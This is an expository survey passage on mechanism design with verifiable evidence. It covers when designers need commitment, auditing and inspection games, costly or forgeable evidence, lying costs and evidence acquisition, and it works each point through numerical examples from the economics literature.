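In the mechanisms described so far, the designer announces a rule, the agents respond, and the designer then applies the rule. Commitment means the designer cannot change the rule after seeing what the agents say and show. A law or a contract may provide commitment, but many employers and buyers decide without a binding rule once they have heard from the agent.

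A designer may want to break a promise to reward unwelcome evidence. For example, a buyer might offer a decent price to sellers who prove their goods are worthless, but would rather pay nothing once a seller has done so. A designer may also regret a threat, as when an employer who has threatened to reject anyone without a certificate meets an applicant who has none but is clearly worth hiring.

Without commitment, the designer chooses the best response to whatever the agents present, and the agents anticipate this. Lacking commitment can never help the designer, because a committed designer could announce the same responses in advance. With hard evidence, it often doesn't hurt the designer either.

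### Rules a listener is willing to follow

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, consider a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. The speaker can present one item of evidence, and the listener wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong views and does not mind which side the guest takes. Of the candidates, 20 percent are hawks, 20 percent are doves, 30 percent are pretenders who can argue either case, and 30 percent are ignorant and can only stay silent. The best rule is to invite anyone who argues a case. The producer's only mistake is then to invite pretenders, which happens 30 percent of the time. If the producer invited nobody, the error rate would be 40 percent.

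Whether the producer wants to keep to this rule depends on what the pretenders do. If they all argue the dovish case, they outnumber the real doves, and the producer should turn away anyone who argues it. If they split evenly between the two cases, a guest who argues the dovish case is a real dove with probability 4/7, so the producer is happy to invite them. The pretenders are willing to split evenly because both cases earn an invitation.

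Glazer and Rubinstein call a rule credible if the listener follows it in some equilibrium without commitment. They prove that every optimal rule is credible when the number of states is finite. Their proof treats each statement as a bridge, and the speakers who make it as people trying to cross a river. Suppose an open bridge carries more unwelcome people than welcome ones. If some of the unwelcome people can use another open bridge where welcome people would still be in the majority, we can move them there without changing who crosses. If no such move solves the problem, the listener could make fewer mistakes by closing some bridges, so the rule was not optimal.

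The employer who hires workers with a score of at least 2/3 in a job of their choice also doesn't need to commit in advance. If workers always show their higher score, t, the other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to t, so the two scores total at least 1 with probability (2t − 1)/t. This probability is at least one half exactly when t is at least 2/3, so the employer would choose the same cutoff after seeing the score.

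A credible rule may still fail in practice because other equilibria can exist. In one equilibrium of the producer's problem, everyone stays silent, and the producer invites nobody and would believe that anyone who did argue a case was probably a pretender.

### When a third option makes commitment valuable

The result can fail if the listener has more than two options. Suppose a manager can give each applicant a senior post, a junior post or a rejection, and all applicants prefer these in that order. Forty percent of applicants suit the senior post and have no documents. The other 60 percent suit the junior post and have a document that proves it, which they can hide. The manager gains 1 from a suitable appointment, loses 1 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 from a rejection.

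A manager who can commit in advance should give the junior post to anyone who shows the document and reject everyone else. Applicants with the document then show it, and the manager gets 0.6 on average. But an applicant without the document must suit the senior post, so the manager would like to appoint them after all. If applicants expect this, those with the document will hide it. In every equilibrium without commitment, the manager gets only 0.2, for instance by giving everyone the junior post (0.6 − 0.4).

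Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with these numbers. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) shows that neither commitment nor randomization helps the listener if the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a concave function cannot fall and then rise. For an applicant who suits the senior post, the manager's payoff falls from 0 to −1 and then rises to 1 as the applicant's outcome improves from rejection to the junior post to the senior one. With only two options, the condition always holds because a straight line joins any two points.

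### Paying sellers who may hide their proof

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016; journal version 2017) study a designer who chooses a reward, such as a price or salary. The agent wants the highest reward, whatever their type. For any belief about the agent, the designer has one ideal reward and is worse off the further the actual reward is from it in either direction. The agent can reveal all their evidence or imitate any type with less evidence, so the nested range condition holds. There are no lotteries over rewards.

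Suppose that a seller's quality is 0 or 100 with equal probability, and that half of sellers hold proof of their quality. A buyer without commitment pays the expected quality. A seller with proof of 100 shows it and receives 100, while a seller with proof of 0 hides it. The silent sellers are therefore the half without proof, whose quality averages 50, and the quarter with proof of 0. They receive

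(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = 33.3.

If everyone were known to hold proof, silence would earn nothing, as with Grossman's apples.

Now let the buyer commit to prices, aiming to minimise the average squared difference between price and quality. The price for proof of 100 should be 100. To make sellers show proof of 0, the buyer must pay at least as much for it as for silence. But these sellers are worth less than the sellers without proof. If the buyer paid them more, lowering their price or raising the price for silence would reduce the error. The best rule therefore gives both groups the same price, s. A quarter of all sellers are then paid s for a quality of 100, and half are paid s for a quality of 0, so the buyer minimises

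0.25 × (100 − s)² + 0.5 × s².

The minimum is at s = 33.3, the price that the buyer would have paid without commitment.

| What the buyer pays | Seller with proof of 100 | Seller with proof of 0 | Seller without proof | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| A generous price for silence | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,875 |
| The best price for silence | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,667 |
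| Ideal prices, if nobody could hide proof | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1,250 |

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose that in equilibrium one type hides evidence to imitate another because the other is worth more to the designer. A mechanism could separate the two only by giving the less valuable type a higher reward than the other, which the designer does not want. The designer therefore never gains from using commitment to separate types that are pooled in equilibrium.

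### Choosing among equilibria

This proof assumes that nobody imitates a less valuable type, which is not true in every equilibrium. Hart and colleagues give the example of a dean who sets a professor's salary and wants it to match the professor's value.

| Professor's evidence | Share of professors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Only bad news | 25% | 30 |
| Only good news | 20% | 102 |
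| Good and bad news | 5% | 42 |

In one equilibrium, professors with good news show it and earn 90, while the others show nothing and earn 50. In another, nobody shows anything and everyone earns 60. A professor who showed good news would earn at most 60 if the dean thought they were at least 70 percent likely to be hiding bad news too. This belief seems odd, since four in five professors with good news have no bad news to hide, but standard equilibrium concepts allow it.

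Hart and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the equilibrium to be truth-leaning. In such an equilibrium, an agent who would earn the same by revealing everything as by hiding something reveals everything. Any agent also has a tiny chance of revealing everything, perhaps by mistake. So if the dean unexpectedly sees good news alone, the most likely explanation is that the professor has no other evidence, the dean pays 102, and the second equilibrium no longer holds. Hart and colleagues prove that all truth-leaning equilibria have the same outcome, which is also the unique outcome of the best mechanism with commitment. Sher's result guarantees only that some equilibrium matches the best mechanism.

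They apply this to a defendant's right to remain silent. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's silence against them, which amounts to a commitment to infer nothing from it. In their model such a commitment cannot help, because the best mechanism relies on the same inferences as the equilibrium. However, the model assumes that the court only wants punishments to fit the facts, and the right may have other purposes, such as protecting suspects from coercion.

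The assumption that all types want more is essential. Suppose a dean faces two equally common types of professor. One has no evidence, is worth 60 and wants as much money as possible. The other has bad news, is worth 30 and wants a salary as close to 50 as possible, because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, both stay silent and earn 45. A dean who can commit promises 35 for showing bad news and 65 for silence. The professor with bad news is then willing to show it, since both salaries are 15 away from 50, and the dean's error falls from 15 to 5 for each type. But the dean would later want to break both promises and pay 30 after seeing bad news and 60 after silence.

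### Several agents with evidence

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several agents whose types are independent. They assume that normality holds and that each agent cares only about the outcome and their own type. The designer's payoff is a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, possibly plus a term that depends only on the outcome. The weight on each agent's payoff depends only on that agent's type and can be negative.

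Ben-Porath and colleagues let preferences vary only in a limited way, called simple type dependence. Each agent i has a function uᵢ, and every type of that agent has either uᵢ or −uᵢ as its utility function. Any two types of the same agent therefore rank the outcomes either identically or in exactly opposite order. For example, if residents share the cost of a hospital, some may want it and others may not. With only two outcomes, the condition places no real restriction on preferences. The officials with three possible postings violate it, because their rankings are neither the same nor exact opposites. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz observe that this restriction helps explain why lotteries have no value in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model.

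The solution treats each agent separately, using a hypothetical game in which the agent presents evidence and the designer tries to estimate the weight that the agent's payoff should receive. The designer then combines the estimates and picks the best outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium built this way gives the same outcome as the best mechanism with commitment.

Suppose a dean has one job to give to either Physics or History, and both want it. Physics has a candidate worth 0 or 100, and History has one worth 40 or 80. The two values are equally likely in each case, and each department can prove its candidate's value half the time. As with the sellers, if Physics offers no proof, its candidate is worth 33.3 on average. If History offers none, its candidate is worth (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 40)/0.75 = 53.3 on average. The dean therefore gives the job to History unless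 Physics proves that its candidate is worth 100. History is a favoured agent, like the town in the hospital example, although the dean never pays for a check.

This mechanism is robust in the sense that each agent does best by reporting honestly and showing all its evidence, whatever the others' types are and whatever they say or show. Physics should show proof of 100 even if it knows what History has presented. The dean can hear the departments in any order and does not need to know what they believe about each other. This would not hold if the departments' types were correlated, because the dean could then use one department's report to test the other's.

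### Why audits need commitment

Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that some problems with costly checks, including the hospital problem, have the same solution as a related problem with evidence. They caution that the designer may still need to commit in advance. In the hospital example, the government paid 0.08 to check a town that reported 0.70. Since the rule makes every town honest, the government already knew the report was true and would have preferred to save the money. But if towns expected it to skip the check, they would exaggerate.

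The inspection game shows what happens when a tax authority cannot commit. A taxpayer with a high income saves 100 by claiming a low one. An audit costs the authority 20 and exposes any lie, and the authority then collects the missing 100 plus a fine of 300. If all taxpayers were honest, the authority would never audit, so those with high incomes would lie. If they all lied and this made audits worth the cost, the authority would audit everyone who claimed a low income, so nobody would lie. Both sides therefore randomise in equilibrium.

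The authority must audit just often enough to make taxpayers indifferent between lying and reporting truthfully. By the deterrence formula, the audit probability is 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25. The authority must also be indifferent about whether to audit, so the average revenue from an audit must equal its cost of 20. If a share q of low-income claims are false, that revenue is q × 400, so q = 0.05.

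The 5 percent is a share of low-income claims, not of the high-income taxpayers who could lie. If 20 percent of taxpayers have high incomes, about 21 percent of them must lie to make 5 percent of low-income claims false. The authority's net gain from taxing high incomes is then 15.8 per taxpayer, compared with 16 if it could commit to auditing a quarter of low-income claims and everyone were honest. The loss is small because the fines pay for the audits. If fewer than 5 percent of taxpayers had high incomes, audits would not be worthwhile even if every high earner lied, so the authority would never audit and every high earner would lie.

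| Change to the example | Audit probability | False share of low-income claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| An audit costs 10 | 25% | 2.5% |
| The fine is 900 | 10% | 2% |
| The fine goes to someone else | 25% | 20% |

When the authority cannot commit to an audit policy, cheaper audits reduce lying without making audits more frequent, because the audit probability depends only on what taxpayers stand to gain and lose by lying. A committed authority could deter lies equally well if someone else received the fine, but an uncommitted one needs an incentive to audit, which receiving the fine provides.

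Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, lets the principal design the contract as well. An agent produces a good at a privately known cost, and the contract must give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. The principal audits more often than with commitment, and asks an agent who reports a high cost to produce more than would be best if the cost were known. A larger order gives a low-cost agent more to gain from overstating the cost, so the principal must audit more often.

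A designer who cannot fully commit can sometimes make up for it by delegating. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as with full commitment by putting a manager in charge of tax audits and paying the manager according to publicly observable totals. The government cannot do as well by running the audits itself and committing to the same totals.

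Another possibility is to limit what the principal learns. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who then picks a contract at random, with probabilities that can depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and so may remain unsure enough about the agent to find an audit worthwhile. This generally does better than letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, where the choice can reveal too much.

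## Evidence that is costly, forgeable or has to be searched for

In most of the models so far, audits cost the designer money but agents present their evidence for free. In practice, agents may have to pay for proof, and some could fake it. Others have no proof yet and must search for it.

### Paying to show genuine proof

Suppose the man who found the rare coin has left it in a distant vault, and bringing it to the sponsor costs him 8. He will not bring it for a reward of less than 8. To leave him 4 better off, the sponsor has to pay 12, two-thirds of which covers the trip.

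Let c(e, t) be the cost to type t of presenting evidence e. In the notation of Bull and Watson's model, partial implementation now requires

u(f(t), t) − c(e(t), t) ≥ u(g(m, e), t) − c(e, t) for every message m and all evidence e.

Requesting evidence at random can save much of the expense. Suppose the sponsor pays 4.80 for a claimed find, asks one claimant in ten to show the coin, and fines anyone who cannot. An honest finder spends 0.80 on average to show the coin and gains 4. Someone without a coin would collect 4.80 nine times in ten, so a fine of 43.20 is enough to deter a false claim.

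Costs can also help the designer. Suppose anyone can pass an exam, but preparing for it costs a skilled worker 5 and an unskilled one 30. If the employer offers a bonus of 20 for passing, only skilled workers will take the exam. This separates the two groups even though both could pass, but every skilled worker spends 5. Kartik and Tercieux, in their work on full implementation, do not allow agents to bear such costs in equilibrium. *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability* (Bull, 2008) studies contracts meant to encourage investment and finds that evidence costs prevent efficient outcomes in some situations and help to achieve them in others. The costs also affect whether people are willing to sign a contract that may later require them to produce evidence.

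Bull (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Moderate Evidence Cost*, shows that a designer who can use payments needs to consider only a class of three-stage mechanisms. With at least two players and complete information, so that each player knows the facts, a mechanism of this type can ensure that nobody produces evidence in equilibrium, because the threat of proof is enough.

For example, suppose a client should pay a builder 40 more for an oak floor than for a pine one, and the builder can prove a floor is oak by buying a laboratory report for 5. The builder names the wood, and the client accepts or challenges the claim. If challenged, the builder decides whether to buy the report.

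| What happens | Extra payment from client to builder |
|---|---|
| Builder says "pine" | 0 |
| Builder says "oak", client accepts | 40 |
| Client challenges, builder shows the report | 50 |
| Client challenges, builder shows nothing | −10 |

A challenged builder who used oak will buy the report, because it leaves them with 45 instead of −10. So the client loses 10 by challenging a true claim but gains 50 by challenging a false one. A builder who used pine would lose 10 by lying. The builder therefore tells the truth, the client accepts the claim, and nobody buys a report. This works as long as the report costs less than 60, the amount it adds to the builder's payment after a challenge.

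### When a lie has a price

False claims can also be costly. In Kephart and Conitzer's *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, type t can claim to be type t′ at a cost c(t, t′), which may reflect the effort needed to pass for t′. Green and Laffont's model is the case in which every lie is either free or impossible.

Suppose a good is worth 2 to everyone, telling the truth is free, and the designer wants to give the good to types 2 and 3 but not to type 1.

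| Type | Cost of claiming "2" | Cost of claiming "3" | If "2" and "3" win | If only "3" wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | claims "2" and gains 1 | does not get the good |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | tells the truth and gains 2 | claims "3" and gains 1 |
| 3 | does not matter | 0 | tells the truth and gains 2 | tells the truth and gains 2 |

Without payments, no truthful mechanism works, because type 1 would claim "2", at a cost of 1, to get a good worth 2. The designer can succeed by giving the good only to those who claim "3", since that claim costs type 1 more than the good is worth. Type 2 then has to lie and claim "3" to get the good.

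In 2016, Kephart and Conitzer linked the success of truthful mechanisms to the triangle inequality, which requires that

c(t, t″) ≤ c(t, t′) + c(t′, t″)

for any three types. The example violates it, because claiming "3" costs type 1 three units, while the two smaller lies cost only one unit each. If every lie is either free or impossible, the inequality reduces to the nested range condition.

If the designer can charge agents, truthful mechanisms are enough whenever lying costs satisfy the triangle inequality. Take any mechanism in which some types pay to lie. The designer can instead ask for the truth, give each type the same outcome as before, and charge it what it used to spend on lying. Honest agents are then as well off as before. If type t claims to be t′, it pays both the cost of that lie and the charge meant for t′. By the triangle inequality, this total is at least what t would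 have paid to copy t′ in the old mechanism, which would not have made t better off. The designer also collects the money that agents used to spend on lying.

In the example, a charge of 1 for the claim "2" happens to be enough to deter type 1, which would gain 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 by lying. If the good were worth 2.5, type 1 would gain 0.5 by lying despite the charge, but rewarding only the claim "3" would still deter it.

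Without charges, the triangle inequality does not guarantee that truthful mechanisms are enough. Suppose claiming "3" costs type 1 only 2, so the inequality holds, and the good is worth 1.5. Rewarding only "3" still works, but if the designer rewards both claims, type 1 can claim "2" at a cost of 1 and make a net gain of 0.5. Green and Laffont's model does not need charges because nobody in it incurs a cost by lying.

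### Asking the same question many times

Deneckere and Severinov study costly lies in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs* (2000) and *Signalling, screening and costly misrepresentation* (2022). The earlier paper shows that even a tiny cost can strongly deter lying if the agent incurs it for every false statement.

Suppose an agent can gain at most 10 by lying, and each false statement lowers the agent's payoff by at least 0.50. The designer can ask for the agent's type 20 times and impose the worst outcome if the answers differ. An agent who repeats the same lie every time loses at least 10, while an honest agent loses nothing. This method can implement any rule if the number of types is finite, every false statement lowers the agent's payoff, and some outcome is worst for every type.

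With a continuous range of types, the same method works for rules that do not change too sharply, if the cost of a lie is at least proportional to its size. It can fail if very small lies cost almost nothing. Suppose a false statement costs the square of its distance from the truth, and passing for a type higher by d gains 2d. If the designer asks 100 times, overstating one's type by 0.001 costs 0.0001 in total but gains 0.002.

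The designer can do better by asking everyone to exaggerate. If agents must add 0.01 to their true type in each of 100 statements, following the instruction costs each of them 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Someone who wants to pass for a type 0.001 higher must exaggerate by 0.011 each time, which costs 0.0121. The extra cost of 0.0021 exceeds the gain. With 1,000 statements and an exaggeration of 0.001, the extra cost of lying still exceeds the gain, and the cost to each agent who follows the instruction falls to 0.001. Deneckere and Severinov prove that this method can approximate any smooth rule for production and payments as closely as desired, while keeping the agents' costs as low as desired.

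They suggest that repeated interviews may work like this when a job candidate has to make a separate effort to mislead each interviewer. The method would not stop someone with a forged diploma, who can show the same forgery to every interviewer. It also relies on honest answers taking no time or effort, but 20 interviews take up much of an honest candidate's time.

### Selling to people who dislike lying

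Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, assume instead that a lie costs the agent a fixed amount C, whatever its size. They cite a review of 72 experiments with 32,503 subjects, which found that people obtained only about a quarter of the maximum payoff available from lying. Experimental results are mixed on whether larger lies cost people more.

A fixed cost of lying satisfies the triangle inequality, since one lie costs less than two. Severinov and Tam therefore use the argument about charges above to show that a seller can limit itself to truthful mechanisms, and then find the most profitable one.

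Suppose a buyer with value v gains vq − q²/2 from a quantity q, before subtracting the price. Production is free, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The efficient quantity is q = v. If buyers can lie about their values without penalty, the seller's most profitable choice is to sell a quantity 2v − 1 to buyers with values above 0.5 and nothing to anyone else, for an average profit of 0.083. Selling more to low-value buyers would tempt higher-value buyers to claim low values.

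If a lie costs at least 0.25, the seller can offer each buyer the efficient quantity v at a price of v²/2, which takes the buyer's whole gain. A buyer who claimed a lower value x would gain at most 0.25 from the lie, since x(v − x) never exceeds that, so lying is not profitable. The seller's average profit doubles to 0.167.

For smaller costs, Severinov and Tam find that buyers with low and high values still get the efficient quantity, while those in the middle get less. The contracts for low-value buyers are too small to be worth lying for, and those for high-value buyers are too expensive. The seller serves every buyer with a positive value if there is any fixed cost, however small.

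Deneckere and Severinov find that the seller also serves everyone when some buyers cannot lie at all and the rest can lie freely. Their example uses the same values and has equal numbers of both kinds of buyer. A buyer with a value of 0.5 who can lie gets about 0.17 units instead of none. The seller can use what they call a password mechanism, in which buyers state their value and then choose from a menu that depends on the value they stated.

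### Forged documents and manipulated scores

In the example of the commission choosing between a bridge, a school and a clinic, Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism still works even if evidence can be forged, because the designer can keep the reward for a refutation below the cost of forging one.

Ann might also want to forge the document that supports the bridge. Suppose that forging it costs her $3, and that all three members falsely name the bridge and Ann forges her document. The designer would still fund the bridge if she alone failed to support the claim, so she could save $3 by not forging. The false agreement is therefore not an equilibrium, however much she wants the bridge.

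This protection relies on other informed agents, whose agreement determines the decision. If the decision depends on a single agent's evidence, that agent gains by forging it whenever forgery costs less than the prize is worth. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) considers agents who have a natural score but can submit a different one, at a cost that depends on their natural score and on their private abilities or tastes.

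For example, suppose a regulator wants to approve products with a quality of at least 60. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and each point added to a product's test score costs 0.05, so a manufacturer will add at most 20 points. With a pass mark of 60, manufacturers of products with a quality between 40 and 60 will cheat and pass. With a pass mark of 80, the regulator makes no mistakes, but manufacturers of products with a quality between 60 and 80 have to spend money on inflating their scores to get the approval they deserve.

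This solution may not be possible if scores have an upper limit. If the highest possible score is 70, a pass mark of 70 lets through every product with a quality above 50. The regulator can reduce these mistakes by approving products that score between 50 and 60 with a small probability. A manufacturer whose product has a quality of 55 would spend 0.75 to reach 70, for a net gain of 0.25. If an honest score of 55 brings approval with probability 0.25, the manufacturer has no reason to cheat. If the regulator sets each probability this way and qualities are spread evenly, it approves only a quarter of the products between 50 and 60 instead of all of them.

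*Score-based mechanisms* finds that in several leading cases, the best approval rule depends only on the submitted score, so agents do not have to report anything else. These rules involve costly screening, as the pass mark of 80 does.

### Searching for evidence

In their 2026 paper, Ben-Porath and colleagues compare two models in which agents know their type but do not yet have any evidence. In the evidence-acquisition model, the agent chooses how to search, finds a random set of evidence, and presents one item from it. For example, a division of a company may test a prototype and choose which results to show head office. In the signal-choice model, the agent chooses a source of information, and the designer sees whatever it produces. For example, a lawyer who calls a witness cannot be sure what the witness will say and cannot hide the answer.

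The best mechanism for the evidence-acquisition model may need seven stages. The agent reports a type, the designer recommends a search, and the agent searches. The agent then reports what they found, the designer requests one item, the agent presents an item, and the designer chooses the outcome.

Normality again makes things simpler. It now requires that each set of evidence M an agent might find contain an item m\* such that any possible set containing m\* also contains everything in M. The designer can then always ask for m\*, whatever the agent's preferences, so agents no longer have to report what they found, even if searching is costly.

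Under normality, the two models are also equivalent, meaning the designer can achieve the same outcomes in both. To translate the first model into the second, we treat each search, together with a plan for what to present after each possible result, as a single signal. Without normality, this translation can hurt the designer, who can no longer influence what the agent presents after the search.

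In this model, evidence can prove an agent's type without being maximal. Suppose skilled applicants always get a reference and half the time also get a certificate, while unskilled applicants get only a certificate. A reference proves that an applicant is skilled, but not that the applicant also has a certificate.

This matters if, for example, skilled applicants prefer a job in the north, unskilled ones prefer the south, and the designer wants to send all the unskilled north and half the skilled to each region. The designer can send anyone who shows a certificate north and anyone who shows a reference south. Skilled applicants with both will show the certificate. The rule would fail if the designer asked applicants with both for the reference instead. Anyone who shows a certificate must always be sent north, because otherwise the unskilled could use one to go south. Skilled applicants with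 both would therefore show a reference only if that also got them sent north. All the skilled applicants could then go north, rather than the half the designer wants.

### Which search to ask for

The designer must still decide which search or signal to recommend. In the main example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a worker can choose any test whose average result equals their true productivity. A worker with a productivity of 40 could take a reliable test that always gives 40, or a risky one that gives 60 two times in three and 0 otherwise. Normality holds because a worker can show the result they got or any lower one.

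The employer can always ask for the reliable test. Suppose the employer used to ask workers with a productivity of 60 for a test that gave 0 or 120 with equal probability. It could instead ask for the reliable result of 60 and flip a coin to decide whether to treat it as 0 or 120. A worker with a productivity of 40 can get a result of 60 two-thirds of the time, so the employer would treat them as having scored 120 one-third of the time. The worker could already do that well with a test that gives 120 one time in three and 0 otherwise, so the change creates no new reason to lie.

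If the employer wants to pay workers exactly what they produce, it can ask them to state their productivity and take the reliable test, then pay the stated amount if the result matches and nothing otherwise. A worker with a productivity of 40 who claims 60 has a 2/3 chance of a matching result and so earns 60 × 2/3 = 40 on average, the same as a worker with that productivity who tells the truth.

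In general, Ben-Porath and colleagues call one of a type's signals more informative than another if some random conversion turns the first into the second. The conversion must turn any signal a type uses into something that type could already have produced, perhaps by choosing among its signals at random. The designer never needs to request the less informative signal, so if each type has a most informative one, the designer can ask for it under every rule.

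The signal that identifies a type most clearly may not be the most informative in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, type 1 has a single source, which always gives "red". Type 2 has a reliable source that always gives "blue" and an uncertain one that gives "red" or "blue" with equal probability. The designer wants to give outcome a to type 1, and an even chance of a or b to type 2. The payoffs are as follows.

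| Outcome | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 3 | −3 |

The designer can achieve this by asking type 2 to use the uncertain source and choosing a after "red" and b after "blue". Type 2 gets 0.5 on average, but would get nothing by using the reliable source.

Suppose the designer instead asks type 2 to use the reliable source and flips a coin between a and b after "blue". Type 2 does better by secretly using the uncertain source. "Red" must always lead to a, because type 1 can produce it after any report and would prefer either of the other outcomes. If the designer used c to punish type 2 for an unexpected "red", type 1 would claim to be type 2 to get c. Type 2 therefore gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from the uncertain source, compared with 0.5 from the reliable one.

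### Searching without a committed designer

In a 2023 draft of the paper, Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that the designer sometimes does not need to commit in advance. One of their conditions always holds when there are only two outcomes, such as hiring and not hiring.

Suppose half the workers in the previous example produce 40 and half produce 60, and the employer gains a worker's productivity minus 50 by hiring them. An employer who can commit should hire everyone who produces 60. Workers who produce 40 could pass for them two times in three, so the employer must also hire two-thirds of those workers to remove their incentive to lie. The average gain is (10 − 2/3 × 10)/2 = 1.67, compared with 5 if the employer knew everyone's productivity.

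Without commitment, the less productive workers take the risky test, and two-thirds of them get a result of 60. Workers with that result produce 52 on average, so the employer is willing to hire them all. The employer rejects those with a result of 0 and again gains 1.67.

Commitment can be valuable when agents can pay to change the facts themselves. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, studies a principal who must accept or reject a proposal. The agent always wants acceptance and can pay to influence a fact that the principal can verify. Suppose that fact is the proposal's quality, and the principal gains the quality minus 50 by accepting. If the principal accepts anything worth accepting, the agent has no reason to pay for a quality above 50, and the principal gains nothing. A principal who can commit might demand 60, but would then have to reject a proposal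 of 55 despite wanting to accept it. Preusser finds that a principal who can't commit typically does no better than one who decides without the evidence. With commitment, the best mechanism sometimes rejects proposals that the principal would rather accept, and sometimes accepts ones that it would rather reject.
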